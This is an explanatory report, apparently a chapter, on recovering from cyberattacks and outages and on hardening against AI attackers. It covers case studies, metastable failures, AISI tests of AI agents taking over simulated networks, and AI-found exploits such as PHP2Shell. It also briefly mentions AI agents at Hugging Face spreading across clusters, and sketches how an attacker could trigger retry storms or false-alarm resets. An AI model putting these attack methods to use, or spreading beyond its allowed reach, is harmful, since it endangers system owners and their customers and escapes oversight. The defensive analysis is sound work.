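Two British retailers came under attack within about a week of each other in April 2025, and in both cases the attackers got in by impersonating someone. Executives of the two companies described the attacks to members of Parliament that July. At Co-op, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the intruders began misusing an employee's account on 25 April, about an hour after getting its password reset, and security software detected the misuse within minutes.

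Staff spent the next day locking accounts, and on the Sunday they restricted remote access. The following Thursday they saw a program inside the network trying to contact the attackers, probably to fetch the ransomware. They blocked it and then cut off all communication in that part of the network. The intruders had reached several of the main controllers, so Co-op kept communication cut off while it rebuilt about 40 key systems. Service returned after around 14 days.

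Marks and Spencer (M&S) noticed intruders on 19 April, two days after they got in. It shut down many of its own systems. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that by the time an attacker makes contact, "your systems are already compromised", and a company then faces weeks of rebuilding, whatever it does. M&S stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed some on 10 June. In July, Norman expected the company to still be replacing background systems in October or November.

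| | Co-op | Marks and Spencer |
|---|---|---|
| From first misuse or entry to detection | Minutes | Two days |
| Ransomware | Blocked before it ran | Attackers had already done most of the damage |
| Shops and card payments | Open | Open |
| Online sales | Normal | Closed for 46 days |
| Main systems back | About two weeks | Several months |
| Effect on profit | £107 million | About £300 million before insurance (early estimate) |

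Co-op probably did better partly because it disconnected sooner, but the two companies differed in other ways that could also have mattered. Co-op had already divided its network into separate zones, so it could close one and keep its tills and website running. Norman said that M&S's mixture of old and new systems made this kind of separation harder. M&S also sold a third of its clothing and homeware online, while Co-op mainly sells food in shops. And Co-op's staff had read in the press that M&S was in trouble, although they didn't get technical details until after they had contained their own attack.

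City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026) reports that the attackers stole the data of all 6.5 million Co-op members. Nearly a month after the attack, S&P Global (2025) noted that stock ordering was back online but that the supply chain hadn't fully recovered. Co-op (2026) attributes the £107 million cost to restricting its own systems, so early isolation is expensive.

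Losses can also continue after the computers are back, as they did at M&S. Norman estimated that closing the online shop cost about £10 million of profit a week, which comes to roughly £66 million for 46 days, so most of the estimated £300 million must have come from elsewhere. Marks and Spencer's *Preliminary results for the 52 weeks ended 28 March 2026* (2026) mention wasted food and summer clothes that had to be sold at a discount later in the year. Profit before one-off items fell by £210 million, even after a £100 million insurance payment, though some of the fall may have had other causes. M&S counted another £131 million of attack costs separately.

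### Three more recoveries

Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. It first restored the systems for paying suppliers, distributing spare parts and registering cars, and began restarting production on 8 October. A car plant can't easily switch to paper, because thousands of parts have to arrive in the right order. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses such incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Many suppliers had no customer for five weeks, even though their own computers were working.

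Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, recovered faster under worse conditions. On 12 December 2023 attackers wiped thousands of its virtual servers, and about 24 million customers lost service. Kyivstar brought the network back in stages and announced full restoration on 20 December. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attackers had been inside since at least May and made several further attempts during the recovery. His agency helped to repel them. Both Kyivstar and the agency had a wartime reason to present the recovery as a success, but customers could check for themselves whether service had returned.

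Cybersecurity Dive reports that on 11 March 2026 attackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, through the company's own Microsoft Intune system. Firms use Intune to set up employees' computers and phones, and to erase them remotely if they are lost. Handala, a group with links to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, but nobody seems to have confirmed that number.

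Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) say that it restored its factories in order of patients' needs. Most sites and critical production lines were working after 15 days, according to Reuters' *Stryker says manufacturing mostly restored after cyberattack* (2026). A regulatory filing of 9 April, summarised by MassDevice (2026), says manufacturing was fully operational and the attack had a material effect on first-quarter results.

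Stryker's attackers took over part of the control plane and used an ordinary reset function to erase machines. A company that gets very good at erasing and rebuilding machines gives the same ability to anyone who steals the right administrator account. Requiring a second administrator to approve any mass erasure would be a sensible precaution, as long as a thief couldn't get into both accounts by stealing a single credential.

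### What separated fast from slow recovery?

| | What was lost | Minimum service | Full service | Cost | What mainly decided the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Nearly the whole network | At once, by hand, at about 80% of volume | 10 days for the core, 5 weeks for everything | $250–300 million | One surviving domain controller |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | IT at 160 sites | At once in the smelters, by hand | Over two months for some office systems | About 800 million kroner | Manual operation and usable backups |
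| HSE, 2021 | About 80% of IT | At once for many services, on paper | 130 days | €51 million in 2021, incomplete | Unknown dependencies |
| British Library, 2023 | Most servers | Reading rooms at once, catalogue after 11 weeks | Several years | Over 10 times the ransom demand | Software that couldn't be reinstalled |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Thousands of virtual servers | Within days, in stages | 8 days | Roughly $95 million in revenue | Staged return with state help |
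| M&S, 2025 | Many systems, partly shut down by M&S | Shops at once, website after 46 days | Several months | £131 million plus lost profit | Old, interconnected systems |
| Co-op, 2025 | About 40 key systems | Shops at once | About 2 weeks, longer for supplies | £107 million of profit | Early isolation of one zone |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Production and business systems | About 5 weeks for car production | Over 2 months | £1.9 billion to the UK economy | No manual way to build cars |
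| Stryker, 2026 | Thousands of wiped devices | About 2 weeks for most factories | 29 days | Material, amount not given in April | Order of patients' needs |

The costs aren't comparable because some cover only repairs, while others include lost sales or suppliers' losses. The recovery times are a little easier to compare, but each organisation decided for itself when it was back to normal.

A working identity system seems to be necessary for a fast recovery, because almost everything else has to wait for it, but it isn't sufficient. The HSE restored its main identity system within days and still needed four months to recover. It lacked a list of its systems, their owners and their dependencies, which is tedious to compile and quickly goes out of date. After the M&S attack, Norman advised other companies to keep a rigorous map of how their systems connect and who has access to them. The map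 also has to be stored where the attacker can't encrypt it. The HSE had no offline copies of its network diagrams.

It is harder to judge how much rehearsal helps. Co-op's leaders had practised almost exactly this scenario and found it a great help. M&S had also run simulations the year before, but Norman said they were nothing like the real thing. Dominic Kendal-Ward, Co-op's general counsel, may have explained the difference when he said the most useful part of the practice was settling how people would make decisions under pressure, since nobody can predict which system will fail. Neither company mentioned practising a full technical rebuild, which a recovery-first owner would do every night.

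Most of these organisations kept going only because they could fall back on manual work. PwC found that the Irish services that coped best were often those that still used paper records, which complicates the case for modernising hospitals. M&S advises companies to make sure they can run on pen and paper for a while. Rob Elsey, Co-op's head of technology, disagrees. He thinks paper is no longer a sustainable fallback and that companies need a second, separate set of systems for their most important work. Norman objects to the expense. Banks pay for that much spare capacity because they can't risk failing, but he doesn't think retailers can afford it. M&S and Elsey may both be right, since Maersk shipped four fifths of its usual volume almost without IT, while Jaguar Land Rover couldn't build cars.

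The strongest evidence is for isolating systems early. In Ireland the same attackers entered connected networks in the same week, and the organisations that acted on their alarms avoided most of the harm. But an organisation can isolate part of its network only if the parts can be separated. The HSE's network was almost entirely undivided, so it had to switch off everything or nothing. Dividing a network is a form of hardening, and in these cases hardening helped recovery as much as backups did.

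M&S and Irish hospitals deliberately slowed parts of their recovery to keep the attackers from coming back. M&S at first allowed nobody to work on its restored systems remotely, and the hospitals reconnected in three stages, starting with internal systems and no internet access. If recovery times alone were compared, an organisation that reopened quickly with the intruder still inside would look better than one that took the time to check properly.

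### Which recoveries become public?

These nine cases are not a representative sample. In the Sophos survey, 55% of ransomware victims said they had fully recovered within a week, but none of the organisations in the table did. Part of the reason is that most companies are smaller, with far fewer than 45,000 PCs. Quick recoveries also rarely make the news. The Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital appear here only because an auditor was investigating the disastrous attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive.

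Some failures also aren't made public. Norman told the committee he had heard that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Databarracks' *Lessons from the British Library cyber incident review* says that some insurers have told victims not to speak publicly. Companies that never recovered, such as those that lost every backup, don't usually publish what they learned. So the cases are better evidence of what slows recovery than of how long it typically takes.

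Almost all the attackers were also human, as far as anyone knows. NotPetya spread by itself, but people wrote and released it without AI. The human attackers often left their victims days to respond. The HSE had a week between the first serious alarm and the ransomware, Co-op had six days and the British Library had two. By contrast, the AI agents at Hugging Face went from one machine to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

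A faster attacker would therefore make early isolation much harder for an organisation that relies on people to investigate alarms. Maersk had only seven minutes, which left it no real chance of isolating its systems early. Automatic isolation could help, although at the British Library a person later reversed the software's automatic block on the first suspicious activity. The other advantages depend less on the attacker's speed. An organisation can prepare an offline copy of the identity system, an accurate list of applications and a way to work by hand beforehand, and these are just as useful however quickly the network fails.

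## When does recovery machinery cause or prolong an outage?

Automatic recovery works best when one part of a system has failed and the rest has capacity to spare. When many parts fail together, their retries, restarts and rebuilds all need computing power at once, which can keep the system down long after someone has fixed the original fault. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, call this a metastable failure, in which a brief trigger overloads the system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. They had seen such failures over a decade of running very large systems, sometimes without any broken hardware or faulty code. The root cause was often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability.

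Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems and health care already knew the problem well.

### How ten slow seconds can close a shop

Suppose the bicycle shop has grown, and its server can answer 1,000 requests a second. Customers send 800, so the load is 80%. If a customer's browser gets no answer within two seconds, it resends the request, up to three times. Then a backup job halves the server's speed for ten seconds.

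1. Requests arrive faster than the server can answer them, and a queue forms. After about three seconds, the wait for a new request is over two seconds.
2. Browsers start to give up and retry. The server has no way of knowing this, so it also works through the abandoned requests, whose answers are now useless.
3. When every attempt fails, each request becomes four, and the load rises to 3,200 a second.
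4. The backup job ends and the server is back at full speed. But the queue now holds about nine seconds of work, so every answer is late and causes another retry.

The server is now fully busy and no customer gets a page. Restarting it empties the queue, but 3,200 requests a second are still arriving, so the wait exceeds two seconds again in less than a second. The owner has to cut the customers' requests to below 250 a second, so that the server can handle them even if each one is attempted four times.

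According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a system always recovers by itself if its normal load, multiplied by the most the feedback loop can amplify it, is still below its capacity.

| Retry rule | Largest multiple of normal load | Safe load |
|---|---|---|
| Three retries per request | 4 | 25% |
| One retry per request | 2 | 50% |
| At most one retry for every ten new requests | 1.1 | 91% |

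The owner would need more than three times as many servers to run at 25% instead of 80%. Limiting retries costs almost nothing. With the last rule, the shop would have recovered as soon as the backup job finished.

Routine resets can also trigger outages. Many sites keep recent answers in a cache, a fast temporary store, to reduce the load on the database. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that can handle 300 requests a second supports 3,000 because the cache answers nine out of ten. If someone restarts the cache, it comes back empty and the database gets ten times the load it can handle. Its answers then time out, so nothing refills the cache. An owner who rebuilds machines every night should therefore replace cache servers a few at a time.

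Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by searching hundreds of public incident reports and adding one case from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. Most of the 22 failures lasted hours, most commonly four to ten, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the failures, and engineers ended over half by reducing the load. The sample can't show how common such failures are, because companies mostly write public reports about severe outages. Some reports were also so vague that the researchers had to use their judgement.

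### Facebook's repair tools went down with its network

On 4 October 2021, a command run during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. According to Facebook (2021), an automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. The servers used to look up Facebook's internet addresses stop announcing their own addresses when they can't reach a data centre, because that normally means a local fault. This time none of them could reach one, so they all stopped announcing their addresses at once, although they were still working.

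Engineers couldn't connect to the data centres in the usual way, and the separate emergency connection was also down. Many of their diagnostic tools needed the missing address service too. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even in person. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* puts the outage at seven hours and reports that employees were locked out of their offices.

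Facebook's head of infrastructure still thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is reasonable for locks and access checks, but security didn't require the emergency connection to fail at the same time as the main one.

### CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file describing new attack techniques to look for. The file made the security program check 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20, and reading the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the file's release to 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal to 05:27. In that time it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

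Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but did much less for those that had. The security program starts while Windows is still loading, so a restarted computer loaded the same bad file and could crash again before downloading the correction. TechSpot reports that many administrators had to go to the machines in person. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of computers to be online again.

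Microsoft has since developed a way for Windows 11 computers to fetch a repair over the network when they can't start. Directions on Microsoft (2025) expects that people will probably still have to deal with PCs one at a time, because a repair may require the key to an encrypted disk. Disk encryption is sensible hardening, but it can hinder repair, as hardening did at Facebook.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent files like this one to everybody at once because they were meant to keep up with new attacks.

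### Amazon's machines couldn't all come back at once

The outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025. Two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says engineers had restored the address by 2:25 a.m. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., so almost 12 of its 14½ hours came after that repair.

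Most of the delay was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A control system there holds a lease on every physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for the more than two hours while it was down. When the database came back, the control system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected control machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

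The backlog then moved to the system that connects new machines to the network. Some machines went into service before their connections were ready, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment. The checks took this equipment out of service, put it back when the next check passed, and removed it again. Engineers had to turn off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m.

Disposable infrastructure depends on being able to start new machines, and during this outage customers couldn't start any for hours, although virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. If the bicycle shop's owner had destroyed her old server at midnight before starting its replacement, she would have had no shop until morning. Something similar happened to Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. When its machines couldn't renew their short-lived credentials, automation tried to replace the machines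 and got stuck, and some customers had to wait until 4:05 a.m. the following day for service to recover.

In a smaller case at Google in June 2025, restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduced on a status page. The programs lacked randomised backoff, which makes each program wait a random and increasing time before retrying. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

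### What could an attacker do with this?

None of these outages was an attack, but a hostile agent could try to cause the same effects on purpose. A metastable failure would be attractive because it takes little effort to trigger. In the shop example, the attacker would have to slow the server for only ten seconds, and the customers' browsers would then keep it down.

A defender who resets machines on weak suspicion also gives an attacker a way to cause resets. Suppose a large site has 25 servers, each of which runs for 12 minutes and then takes 30 seconds to reset. On average, 24 are online, and each is 80% busy. Without breaking into anything, an attacker could set off enough false alarms that each server runs for only two minutes between resets. On average, five servers would then be offline and the other 20 would be 96% busy, so a small rise in traffic could start a retry loop.

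An attacker can also benefit from blocking resets. If the owner follows the lesson from Virginia and keeps the old server until a new one is ready, an intruder on the old server can stay there by preventing new ones from starting. The owner therefore needs a time limit, after which she takes the old server offline even if that closes the shop.

The update channel would give an attacker the most power. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, and an attacker who controlled such a channel could send a much more harmful one, as the NotPetya attackers did to Maersk.

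### Which safeguards help?

**Staged rollout** limits how many machines a bad update can reach. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending new files to a small test group first, then to increasingly large groups, with time between stages to look for crashes. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files. If only 1% of the affected computers had received the July file in the first round, about 85,000 would have crashed. However, the last group gets its protection later, which matters more when attackers can use a new flaw within hours. An owner might shorten the stages for an urgent fix, but skipping the first one would be risky because urgent fixes have usually had less testing.

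**Limits on automatic resets** stop a faulty check from taking out a whole service. AWS is adding a cap on how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove when health checks fail. If each of the shop's four servers has a 1% chance of being down at any moment, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are down at once is about four in a million. So if a check reports that, either the check is probably wrong or the servers have a common problem, which could be an intruder. When the cap is reached, the system should therefore call a person rather than ignore the alarm.

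**Load shedding** means refusing some requests early so that the server can answer the rest in time. The shop's owner could accept 240 customer requests a second until the queue is gone, starting with customers who already have something in their basket, and then gradually admit the others. AWS plans to limit the work sent to one of its systems according to the length of the queue. Facebook brought its services back gradually, partly because the sudden return of tens of megawatts of demand could have damaged electrical systems.

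**An independent route to the controls** would have helped Facebook most. This route should use a different network, login system and address service from the system it is meant to repair. For the shop, it could be as simple as a second administrator login that doesn't depend on the shop's own email, with the details kept on paper in a safe. The extra route also gives attackers another way in, so it needs strong protection. Someone also has to test it with the main route switched off.

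### What can resilience engineering measure?

Chaos engineering means causing failures on purpose, under supervision, to see whether a system survives them. An early example is Chaos Monkey, the tool that kills servers at random. Facebook runs "storm" drills in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook credits these drills with the smooth return of its services after the 2021 outage, because engineers knew how to raise the load without causing new crashes. But it had never practised losing the network that connects its data centres, which is what failed in that outage.

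A test can also cause the failure it is meant to detect. On a busy day at Twitter, engineers put extra load on an important service to check that it could handle it. Huang and colleagues describe how longer queues used up memory, the program then spent more time freeing memory, and the queues grew further. The engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes until they restarted the service. It was better to find this during a test, with people watching. These are companies' accounts of their own drills, and they don't show whether companies that run drills recover faster than similar ones that don't.

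Load, timeouts and failures combine in too many ways to test them all on a live service. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) suggest using mathematical models and simulations to predict which conditions are dangerous. AWS is taking a more direct step by building tests for the lease-recovery process that collapsed in Virginia.

Štěpán Davidovič argues in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Google, 2021) that mean time to repair, the MTTR in the availability formula, is a poor guide to progress, though many companies use it as one. He ran simulations on the incident records of three companies, which contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to slides by Nash (2022). Each simulation drew two groups of incidents and shortened every incident in one of them. The average still came out worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations for the three companies, according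 to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*. A company could therefore easily conclude that a recovery product had failed when it had worked, or the reverse.

The reason is that a few incidents last far longer than the rest. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, repeated the exercise with logarithms of the durations, which reduces the influence of the longest ones. In his model these logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.25. With n incidents before a change and n after it, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about

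1.25 × √(2/n)

With 100 incidents in each group, that is 0.18. A 10% improvement changes the average by 0.105, which is smaller than the noise, and Benninghoff's test detected it in about 9% of trials. He needed 4,000 incidents in each group to detect it reliably. Halving repair times changes the average by 0.69, and 100 incidents in each group were enough to detect that.

Some researchers conclude that organisations should stop using such averages. Benninghoff agrees that they should stop using the ordinary mean, but thinks repair times are still useful for comparing many organisations at once. A single organisation can't learn much from its own break-ins, because it has a large public security incident only about once every three to ten years.

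The average outage length also understates how long customers wait. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives the example of a service whose typical outage lasts 30 minutes, but where one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The mean is just over an hour. Long outages affect many more customers than short ones, so the average customer who runs into an outage hits one lasting about six hours. Customers arrive halfway through on average, so they wait about three hours.

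The bicycle shop's owner has better data because she rebuilds her server every night. If those rebuilds usually differ in length by only about 10%, she could detect a 10% improvement by comparing a month of timings before a change with a month after it. But she couldn't use those timings to predict how a rebuild would go on a night when thousands of her hosting company's other customers are also trying to rebuild.

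## How well does hardening hold up against AI attackers?

If hardening keeps an attacker out of a system, nobody has to rebuild it. In his September 2026 MalwareTech essay, Marcus Hutchins argues for hardening on the grounds that defenders who wait for an alarm will be too slow to stop an attack that takes minutes.

### Defences that don't depend on speed

Hutchins's main example is the theft of login secrets. An intruder who controls one employee's computer can often copy secrets that other people's logins have left in its memory, and use them to reach more important machines. A company can watch for this theft, but then someone has to check the alert, declare an incident, agree on a response and lock the stolen accounts. He says this process can take days. AI can speed up the checking, but many products sold for this do nothing about the later steps.

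The company can also make the theft useless, using measures that work just as well against a faster attacker. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps the secrets in an isolated area that the rest of the operating system can't reach. Another feature, LAPS, gives every computer a different administrator password, so a stolen one opens only one machine. Firewall rules can stop employees' computers from connecting to each other, which they rarely need to do. Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, would have limited what the shared credential at Hugging Face could access.

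Hutchins wants software to respond to alarms that are hardly ever wrong by isolating the computer and locking the account at once. Staff can reconnect a computer later, but "you can't un-ransom a network". He also recommends assumed-breach exercises, in which testers start with a workstation or a stolen password and the company practises keeping them away from anything valuable. He shares recovery-first design's assumption that attackers will sometimes get in, and concludes from it that the most useful defences are inside the network.

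Hutchins works for Expel, which sells monitoring by security analysts. His view that companies rely too much on monitoring doesn't obviously help Expel's business, but his criticism of rivals that sell AI analysts probably does. A test by Simbian, a company in the same market, gives that criticism some support. SecurityBrief reports that current AI models in the test fell well short of working as defenders on their own.

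A bigger difficulty is that a network may lack a measure that would stop an AI attacker. Both Windows features have existed for about ten years, but Hutchins admits that executives often see hardening as slow, expensive and disruptive.

### AI attackers on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful tests of how far AI models get by themselves. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated targets, a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. The model starts with access to the network, so the tests don't cover the initial break-in.

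The early 2026 test behind Hutchins's cost estimate used the company network. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Hutchins stresses the seven failures because the network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended.

Later results weaken that argument. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. But the newer version also completed the industrial attack three times in ten, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes the most recent comparison, in which GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32-step attack.

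Small changes in an attacker's reliability at each step greatly change its chance of completing a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completes the attack three times in ten would succeed at 96.3% of the steps, and one that completes it six times in ten would succeed at 98.4%. If better defences cut that 98.4% to 95%, the rate of complete takeovers would fall from 60% to 0.95³², or about 19%. Real steps differ a lot in difficulty, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a defence can be useful even if it stops only a small share of attempts at each step.

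An attacker can regain some of this by spending more on computing. AISI found that each multiplication of the computing budget brought a similar gain, with no sign of levelling off. Cheaper models are also catching up. The Decoder reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, trail the leading ones by about seven months on the company network. AISI treats that estimate as weak evidence because it rests on few scenarios.

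None of these tests measures what Hutchins recommends. The simulated networks also have no defensive software, and AISI notes that models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a more realistic network, with defences and intrusion sensors. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrator control. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting tools, which a real attacker would use. As the article's title indicates, its AI threat ranking no longer held once a cheap piece of software was added.

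### What AI does for defenders

The skills that let a model attack software also let the software's owner find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla announced in April 2026 that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity.

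Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview, released within a few months of it, succeeded 181 times. The tests left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a web page that has taken over part of the browser, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

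Finding flaws one at a time works only if developers don't add new ones just as quickly. Google has reduced the number of new flaws in Android by writing more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin, while leaving most of the old code alone. These languages prevent most of the small mistakes that, in C and C++, can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, and their number fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Engineers chose this approach, and most of the improvement came before AI models could do much to help.

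Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program can't behave in certain ways. It used to be so laborious that the proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026).

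The proofs cover particular security properties under stated conditions. For one library, they show that single-threaded test programs built for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some of the possible inputs. But the proofs don't cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. A proof about memory errors also doesn't rule out other security failures, such as a stolen password or a shop that lets customers see each other's orders.

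Wrong settings can leave even sound software open to attack. AISI used several AI models to check a copy of its own cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. One of the wrong settings would have let an attacker impersonate users. A company could run such a check regularly, though an attacker can use the same models to look for the same mistakes.

### How quickly must a defender patch?

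A patch protects nobody until people install it, and once it is released, attackers can use it to find the flaw. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, that let an outsider take over a site. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took about ten hours and $25 of computing to find it. Others published demonstrations of the attack within hours of the patch, and real attacks followed in less than two days.

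ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild* reports that on the campaign's busiest day, 98 internet addresses made 7,214 connections to the company's 498 sensors. Much of the campaign's traffic only looked for WordPress sites or checked whether they had the flaw, so counting every connection as an attack would exaggerate the number of attacks.

Verizon's 2025 data breach report found that companies had completely fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in firewalls and similar devices, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers were already moving faster than that before AI tools became good at finding flaws. Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023.

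Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders know it exists. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, that attackers were using from 23 February. The company did not warn of it until 28 April, so even an owner who installed every update within a minute would have been exposed for those 64 days.

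Patching still makes an enormous difference to ordinary mass attacks. Bassill, in *Three weeks with the door open*, examined one campaign that used several old flaws:

| Software with the flaw | Sites attacked | Sites compromised | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze, a WordPress add-on | 45,057 | 17,064 | 38% |
| ThemeREX Addons | 46,648 | 3,378 | 7% |
| JCE, an editor for Joomla sites | over 560,000 | 77 | about 0.01% |

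A patch for the Breeze flaw had been available for months, but many owners hadn't installed it. Most owners had fixed the JCE flaw. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attackers could search for sites with a particular version of Breeze and skip the rest. Even so, target selection alone can't easily explain a difference of more than 2,000 times.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, including those that run on WordPress. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, while attackers were already trying to exploit them.

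The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing another problem. If a request ran out of memory at a particular moment, PHP could later treat half-finished data as valid. Nobody could show that an attacker could use this. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs, and the security team, which decided by consensus, kept stopping and restarting the work. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

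AI-assisted research ended the argument. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit through a programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted OpenAI models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 11 August Calif reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The maintainers then made the repair their top priority, but releasing it still took 71 days. Meanwhile, they let the largest hosting companies prepare in secret.

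| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers start to circulate online |
| 21 October, 03:02 UTC | Cloudflare begins filtering attack traffic for its customers |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches, and many sites go offline |
| 24 October | Attackers run commands on a researcher's decoy servers |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms exploitation |

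Hundreds of websites went offline amid concern over two flaws in PHP (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*, a summary of a BBC report, says that Finland closed its public government web services and Wikipedia's owner took some systems offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that couldn't fix the problem to consider going offline. Going offline makes a site unavailable for a few hours, but the owner can reverse it, unlike a theft of customer data.

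InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other owners spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. The bicycle shop's owner would have had an easier time, because her nightly rebuild includes the latest updates and would have installed the patch by the next morning.

#### What attackers did with the flaws

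There were few confirmed victims in the first week or so. According to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim when it couldn't confirm the connection.

*PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers started 35 commands on three decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. This was the first good public evidence that the flaws worked outside a laboratory. Karimi warned that his unusual configuration made the attack easier, so the result doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere.

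The most serious claim comes from the Israeli security company Dream, as reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Dream says an attacker listed about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and compromised 24. It found traces of several AI tools, including Claude Code and DeepSeek, but a person seems to have directed the work. PHP2Shell alone didn't give full control, so the attacker had to combine it with a flaw in Linux. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only installed a backdoor, which stays open even after PHP is patched.

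By 29 October the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen only about six other successful attacks. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the secrecy before the release, which largely held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit and most attacks had to be adapted to the particular server. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of victims can't settle that, since it would be low whether the warnings had worked or had been unnecessary. But the case shows that defenders can still win when the people who find a flaw tell them first.

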